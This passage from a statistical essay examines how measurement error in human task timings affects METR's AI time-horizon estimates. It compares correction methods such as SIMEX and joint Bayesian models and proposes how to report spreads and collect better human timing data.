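The draws in the fourth row flatten the slope by exactly as much as before, even though they have the correct average and variance, because their random part is unrelated to difficulty. A task that AI systems find unusually hard for its label is more likely to be longer than its label, and draws that leave out the AI results lose this connection.

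Kwa and colleagues used draws of the second kind in the original METR paper. They multiplied every task length by a random factor from the observed distribution of baseline times, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how the forecast date of an AI system with a one-month horizon would change. This tests how sensitive the forecast is to further noise and was not meant to remove the noise already in the data. It probably did little harm to the central forecast, because Barry found that length error barely affected the 50% horizons of systems from that period.

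### A joint model of timings and AI results

A joint model treats each true length as unknown and estimates it together with everything else. In its simplest form, it has five parts:

log time of a successful baseline = t + baseline error

log of an expert estimate = t + estimate error

t = a draw from the distribution of true lengths in the suite

θ = t + family effect + ε

probability of success = logistic(κ(log h − θ))

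The baseline and estimate errors have separate variances, ω_b² and ω_e², and ε has variance σ². The fourth line sets the intercept to 0 and the slope to 1, so difficulty is measured in log time. The equivalent-time multiplier for a task within its family is then exp(σ). In the last line, h is the system's typical 50% horizon. To get a marginal 80% horizon, the analyst still has to average over the family effect and ε.

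The last two lines resemble Nguyen and Fithian's main model, except that their model uses recorded length and a flexible curve. In their checklist for measures of this kind, they ask whether the human times are accurate and, if not, whether the analysis can account for the error, but they assumed that the answer was satisfactory. An extended version of their model could keep the curve and the allowance for repeated runs that agree too often, but it would have to average over possible true lengths as well as possible difficulties.

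A Bayesian version also needs a prior for each unknown, a distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Priors affect the results most where the data are weakest. Repeated baselines of the same task provide good evidence about ω_b², but with only one recorded time per task, the priors would largely determine the results, as Moss warned in the discussion of *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

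The estimate error, ω_e², is harder to measure. Tasks with both an estimate and a baseline provide direct evidence. Without them, a joint model can only compare residuals. If σ² is the same for all tasks, any extra spread among those with expert estimates must come from errors in the estimates. But some of these tasks have estimates because everyone failed them. If their real difficulty also varies more, the model will wrongly count that variation as estimate error.

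### What AI results can reveal about human times

In a joint model, the AI results also change the estimated true lengths. Suppose a task has a recorded length of one hour, but the AI results show it is as hard as a typical eight-hour task. The table gives the model's best estimate of its true length, assuming its difficulty is known exactly and true lengths vary widely across the suite.

| Source of the one-hour length | Genuine heterogeneity (σ²) | Best estimate of true length |
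|---|---|---|
| Four successful baselines | 1.95 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Expert estimate | 1.95 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Expert estimate | 0.50 | 4 hours 11 minutes |

Under the model, nearly all of the discrepancy is due to real difficulty if the task's timing is reliable. The task is probably longer than its label if the timing is poor and tasks of equal length rarely differ much in difficulty.

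This is the right use of the evidence if the model is correct, but it makes the estimated human times depend partly on AI performance. Suppose messy tasks are harder for AI systems but no slower for people. A model with no term for messiness will overestimate how long those tasks take people, and so treat part of a real difference in difficulty as a difference in length. New AI results could also change the estimated length of an old task, and therefore the estimated horizons of earlier systems. Liu and colleagues go furthest, predicting human times from AI results on benchmarks that have no timings.

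An analyst could prevent this by estimating true lengths from the timings alone, but lengths drawn that way flatten the slope again. A better safeguard is to fit the model both ways and find the tasks whose estimated lengths change most, since those are worth timing again.

### Adding the failed attempts

A joint model can also include the unsuccessful human attempts that METR discards, by treating them as censored observations. If someone works for c hours without success, the model uses the probability that a person would need more than c hours, given the task's true length.

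Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after six. METR would record four hours. If log completion times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.78, the true length that best fits both attempts is about 6 hours 50 minutes.

The usual method assumes that the decision to stop is unrelated to how much longer the person would have needed. METR's procedure makes this doubtful, because Kwa and colleagues encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. Someone who gives up after an hour may have needed ten more, but the model would treat the attempt as if a computer crash had ended it. The estimated length would still be too short, though probably closer to the true length than if the analyst had ignored the attempt. Barry says he could not include failed human attempts in his analysis.

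### An unreviewed implementation

The data science student who found the heavy tails in METR's human times was building a model of this kind. He described it in a comment under Moss's post and published the code. No one appears to have reviewed it, so the results are preliminary.

He compared three distributions for the baseline errors by scoring how well each predicted individual human times left out of the fit. Higher scores are better.

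| Distribution of human times | Score |
|---|---|
| Student-t on the log scale | −1097.5 |
| Log-normal | −1164.9 |
| Weibull | −1219.3 |

A Student-t distribution looks like a normal one but makes extreme values more likely. The Weibull distribution, which Moss had suggested, fits worst because the logs of Weibull times always have a longer tail on the fast side, whereas the actual times have a longer tail on the slow side. The Student-t is symmetrical, so it can't reproduce that skew either, and a skewed distribution with heavy tails might fit better still.

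The choice of distribution affects how much one slow attempt changes a task's length. Three baselines of 30 minutes, 40 minutes and 6 hours have a geometric mean of 76 minutes. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 puts the centre at about 41 minutes, because it treats the six-hour attempt as an outlier. That is sensible if the person was distracted, but it makes the recorded length too short if a third of skilled people really get stuck for hours.

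The student also raised the standard deviation of his prior for the error in expert estimates from 0.8 to about 1.25, after reading Barry's remark about how inaccurate the estimates were. He reports that this changed little, but doesn't say which results he compared. In the variance split from METR's suite, the same change would lower the multiplier from about 4.0 to 3.5, so a small effect is plausible.

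The comment gives no value for σ, so readers would have to run the code to find out how much of Moss's residual standard deviation of 1.51 would remain. Barry's comments about his own Bayesian model don't give a value for σ either.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What it corrects | Does it give σ²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping | A maximum length | Overestimates at the top of the range | No |
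| SIMEX | The size and form of the errors, and a curve for the extrapolation | The average effect of error on any fitted result | Only if applied to the residual spread |
| Regression calibration | The error variance and the distribution of true lengths | The slope | Only after subtracting the remaining length error |
| Joint model | Individual timings, a distribution for every part and priors | The slope, the residual and the horizons together | Yes, with a measure of its uncertainty |

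SIMEX is the most practical way to correct a published horizon, because the analyst can keep the existing model and refit it to altered data. A joint model is better for estimating the spread in difficulty, because it uses the individual timings and shows how uncertain the split between length error and real difficulty is. It also has the most assumptions that could be wrong. An analyst can test it by simulating a suite with a known σ, adding errors like METR's and checking whether the model recovers that σ. Barry plans to use both simulations and Bayesian modelling in future work on length error.

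## How to report the spread and collect better human times

Moss's factor of 4.7 is one standard deviation. If the residuals are normal, the middle 80% of tasks with the same recorded length span a factor of about 53 in equivalent time. A news article could easily summarise the result as "tasks of the same length differ 4.7-fold in difficulty", and many readers would take 4.7 as the gap between the easiest tasks and the hardest. That summary also omits that the lengths are recorded ones, so it presents errors in the human times as differences between tasks.

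### Wording for different levels of evidence

| What the analyst knows about length error | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Among tasks with the same recorded length, one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to a 4.7-fold difference in length. We treated the human times as exact, so this is an upper estimate of the real differences between tasks. |
| Its rough size, from other evidence | Among tasks of the same true length, one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to a 3.3- to 4.1-fold difference in length, depending on how noisy the human times are. |
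| Enough to fit timings and AI results together | Among tasks of the same true length, one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to a 3.7-fold difference in length (95% credible interval 2.7 to 5.0). Our priors put the standard deviation of the error near 0.8 for one timing and 1.1 for an expert estimate. |

The numbers in the last row are invented, because nobody has reported σ from a joint fit.

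In the first wording, 4.7 is an upper estimate, which is true only if the curve and the model are right. A very flexible curve can follow individual tasks closely and shrink their residuals. The spread also narrows if researchers leave out tasks that no system solves, or if an expert guesses long times for tasks that AI systems are known to fail.

The range in the second wording comes from trying different assumptions about the noise. It is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 228 tasks. The interval in the third wording includes that uncertainty, but it depends on the priors. Analysts should therefore show the prior for each error variance next to the fitted result. If the two look the same, the data added almost no information about that variance, and the interval for σ partly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

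### What to publish with the figure

This table shows the details that should accompany a spread, filled in for METR's current suite.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Naive spread | Multiplier of 4.7 for one standard deviation |
| Type of length | Recorded, treated as exact |
| Curve | Straight line in log time |
| Tasks with expert estimates | 29% of all tasks, and 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more |
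| Naive spread, timed tasks only | Not published |
| Assumed error variance | 0.61 divided by the number of successful timings; 1.10 for an expert estimate; 0 for SWAA tasks |
| Spread after allowing for length error | Multiplier of 3.7 (3.3 to 4.1 in the sensitivity table) |

The missing entry most worth adding is the spread for timed tasks alone, because it requires no assumption about how good the expert estimates are.

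Reports should break down the share of estimated human times by task length, because an overall figure of 29% doesn't show how few long tasks anyone has timed. In METR's original suite, 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, compared with 5 of 31 now. The share of estimates may matter even more in future, because METR's November 2026 update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is a natural place for this breakdown.

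The sensitivity table below shows how the corrected spread depends on the assumed noise. It gives the spread as an equivalent-time multiplier, after subtracting length error and correcting the slope. It assumes two successful timings for each timed task, the low end of the two or three that Moss calls typical for HCAST in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

| Error SD of one timing | Error SD of an estimate: 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
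|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.78 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Uncertainty about the expert estimates changes the answer about twice as much as uncertainty about the timings, so better evidence on the estimates would narrow the range more.

Even the most pessimistic cell leaves a multiplier of 3.3, so dismissing the whole spread as noise would be a mistake. In the earlier example, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours solves a typical 40-minute task 80% of the time. Someone who believed that all 40-minute tasks were equally hard would expect it to fail 20% of them, but with the real differences between tasks included, it would fail about 28%. Treating an outlier as a timing error also gives researchers a reason not to examine it, and some outliers are broken tasks that more timing would not fix.

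### What resampled confidence intervals leave out

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

Every task keeps its recorded length in every sample, so if the longest lengths tend to be overestimates, the whole interval shifts upward. Adding tasks timed the same way makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows while the bias stays the same. In an earlier example, a system with a true 50% horizon of 12 hours appeared to have one of 15 hours. With an interval that extends a factor of two either side, METR would report 7.5 to 30 hours, which includes the true value. With sixteen times as many tasks, the interval would shrink to roughly 12.6 to 17.8 hours and exclude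 it.

The bootstrap handles random variation much better. A task with a badly overestimated length appears in some samples and not in others, so the results vary as they would if METR had built and timed a new set of tasks. Because the bootstrap draws whole families of tasks, it also captures errors shared within a family. It misses errors common to many families, such as one researcher's habit of guessing high or a pool of contractors who work unusually fast.

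*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the effects of random and consistent errors in the human times. Adding uncertainty in these times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. This small increase is what one would expect if resampling tasks already captures most of the random variation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because a consistent error shifts all horizons by a similar factor. AI wrote practically all of the code, so someone should check these figures independently.

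ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but Barry's SIMEX correction for random error in task lengths lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. The two adjustments can't simply be multiplied, because counting the failures would change the errors that SIMEX corrects. But reporting only one of them would mislead readers about which way the published horizon is likely to be wrong.

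For the strongest systems, the intervals are so wide that they cover most of the plausible bias. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Barry could not rule out a noise correction anywhere from 0% to 60%, which would put the horizon between about 5 and 12 hours. That whole range is in the lower part of the interval, so readers shouldn't consider 66 hours as plausible as 5.

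A horizon therefore needs a sensitivity table alongside its interval. Barry's analysis for METR comes close to providing one, listing each source of uncertainty with its likely effect. He roughly judges that 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20% to account for length noise, though he finds it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

### Choosing the right spread for the purpose

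An analyst predicting whether an AI system will succeed on a new task with a recorded length should use the naive spread, because that length will contain errors too. Ideally, the spread should come from tasks whose lengths were obtained in the same way. A manager who guesses task lengths about as well as METR's experts should therefore use the multiplier expected for the estimated tasks, about 5.7, rather than the 4.5 expected for the timed ones.

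Comparisons between AI systems depend much less on either spread, because the systems attempt the same tasks. In his note on limitations for METR, Kwa says error bars are somewhat smaller for relative comparisons than for single systems, because performance is correlated. METR's published intervals don't show this, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system. To compare two systems, an analyst should draw one bootstrap sample of tasks, estimate both systems' horizons from it, record their ratio, and repeat.

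Analysts can also compare systems on the ability scale from item response theory, without converting to hours. Nguyen and Fithian suggest this for cases where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The abilities from their main model, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996), so the order of the systems doesn't depend on getting every human time right. Errors in task length matter more for claims about how many hours separate two systems, especially when one is near the top of the suite's range.

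Researchers who study why some tasks are hard need σ², which captures real differences in task difficulty. If they relate residuals to a feature such as messiness, they should also include the source of each recorded length in the model. Messy tasks are probably more likely to have lengths estimated by experts, so without this term an effect of timing quality could be mistaken for an effect of messiness.

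### Recording human times

Most benchmarks don't publish enough information for any of this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents and found that only GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, gives a clear human time for each level of difficulty. The original papers for SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld give no human times.

Some reporting standards from another area of AI testing would also suit task lengths. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose when they test AI models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. If they compare a model with people, they should state how many took part and how the human test differed from the AI one. If they rely on expert judgment instead, they should explain how they obtained it and why it is a useful comparison.

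For time horizons, the most useful release would be a file with one row for every human attempt.

| Information | What analysts could do with it |
|---|---|
| Time worked, including on failed attempts | Estimate the timing noise and treat failures as minimum times |
| Reason for stopping | Tell people who got stuck from people who lost interest |
| Anonymous code for each person | Check whether faster people attempted the harder tasks |
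| Source of the recorded length | Fit a separate spread for each source |
| Whether the estimator had seen AI results | Find estimates that AI performance may have influenced |
| Previous recorded lengths | See how revisions changed the horizons |

None of this would reveal the content of METR's private tasks.

The personal codes would show whether METR gives harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test and has asked METR for data on. If it does, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. Going from a one-minute horizon to a 16-hour one takes 9.9 doublings. If the people who did the one-minute tasks would need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks, the increase is 10.9 doublings, and the true doubling time is 9% shorter than the published one.

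METR already publishes some of this information, but it is easy to miss. Moss, for example, missed the individual timings that Korenblit found. The labels in the public data distinguish only baselines from estimates, but METR's web page mentions a third source, quality-assurance tests. A person finished the task in those tests, so the times are probably more accurate than a guess and should have their own label.

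Benchmark developers should also choose some tasks at random and have several people complete each one. Tasks with surprising AI results have larger timing errors than average, so an analyst who retimed only those tasks would attribute too much of the spread to noise. In the worked split, the average error variance was 0.45, but it would be about 0.70 for tasks whose residuals are two standard deviations from the line. Zhao describes a similar problem with repeated AI runs. In one of his examples, a measure whose correct value is 1 comes out at 1.14 if harder tasks are more likely to be included, and at 1.73 if easier ones are.

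The random subset needs to be fairly large. The earlier standard error of 20%, from timing 50 tasks twice, assumed normally distributed errors. With tails as heavy as those Korenblit found, the standard error would be about 35%, and reducing it to 20% would take around 150 tasks.

Testing expert estimates takes much less work than collecting extra timings, because nobody has to do the tasks again. The people who estimate lengths for untimed tasks could also estimate some timed ones, without seeing the human times or any AI results. This would narrow the range in the sensitivity table more than extra timings would.

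### How many people to time per task

A benchmark developer with a fixed budget can build more tasks or time more people on each one. Suppose there are J tasks with n successful timings each. The variance of an average across the suite, such as the average difficulty of one-hour tasks, is then roughly

(σ² + ω₁²/n) / J

ω₁² is the error variance of a single timing, and σ² is the variance from real differences in task difficulty, in log-time units. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, but timing each task more times reduces only the part from timing error.

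If a task costs C to build, check and run AI systems on, and a timing costs c, then a budget B pays for J = B/(C + nc) tasks. Substituting this gives

variance = (σ² + ω₁²/n) × (C + nc) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n. One is σ²nc, which grows with the number of timings, and the other is ω₁²C/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

n = √((ω₁²/σ²) × (C/c))

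If ω₁² = 0.61, σ² = 1.9 and a task costs ten times as much as a timing, n is √(0.32 × 10), or about 1.8. The best whole number is 2.

| Timings per task | Variance compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% higher |
| 2 | Lowest |
| 3 | 3% higher |
| 5 | 15% higher |
| 10 | 48% higher |

The exact number of timings per task matters little between one and three. Tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty that money is better spent on adding tasks than on measuring each length precisely. But the formula minimises only random error, so anyone who wants to measure σ² itself, or to reduce the flattening of the slope, has reason to collect more timings than the formula gives. In any case, estimating ω₁² requires at least two timings for some tasks.

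The rule is hard to apply to long tasks because timing them is so expensive. If one timing costs as much as the task itself, the formula gives n = 0.57, less than one person per task. Failed attempts lower n further. If half of attempts succeed, each successful timing costs about twice as much, which divides n by 1.4.

If random error is the only concern, estimating the lengths of long tasks is often more cost-effective than timing them, so benchmark developers who rely on estimates for their longest tasks are making a reasonable choice. An expert estimate has an error variance of 1.10, compared with 0.61 for a single timing, but it costs almost nothing. With the figures above, estimating lengths and spending the savings on more tasks beats timing one person per task whenever a timing costs more than about a fifth as much as the task.

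The measure doesn't detect consistent errors. If experts overestimate every long task by a factor of two, adding more estimated tasks won't reveal it. METR could check this by picking 16 of its 26 estimated long tasks at random and getting one successful timing for each. The average gap between the estimates and the timings would show any consistent error to within a factor of about 1.9. If the tasks take 16 hours on average and half of the attempts succeed, this would take about 500 hours of work, a fifth of what METR used for its original suite. Analysts would have to count the time spent on each failed attempt as a minimum completion time, because using only the successes would make the estimates look too long.
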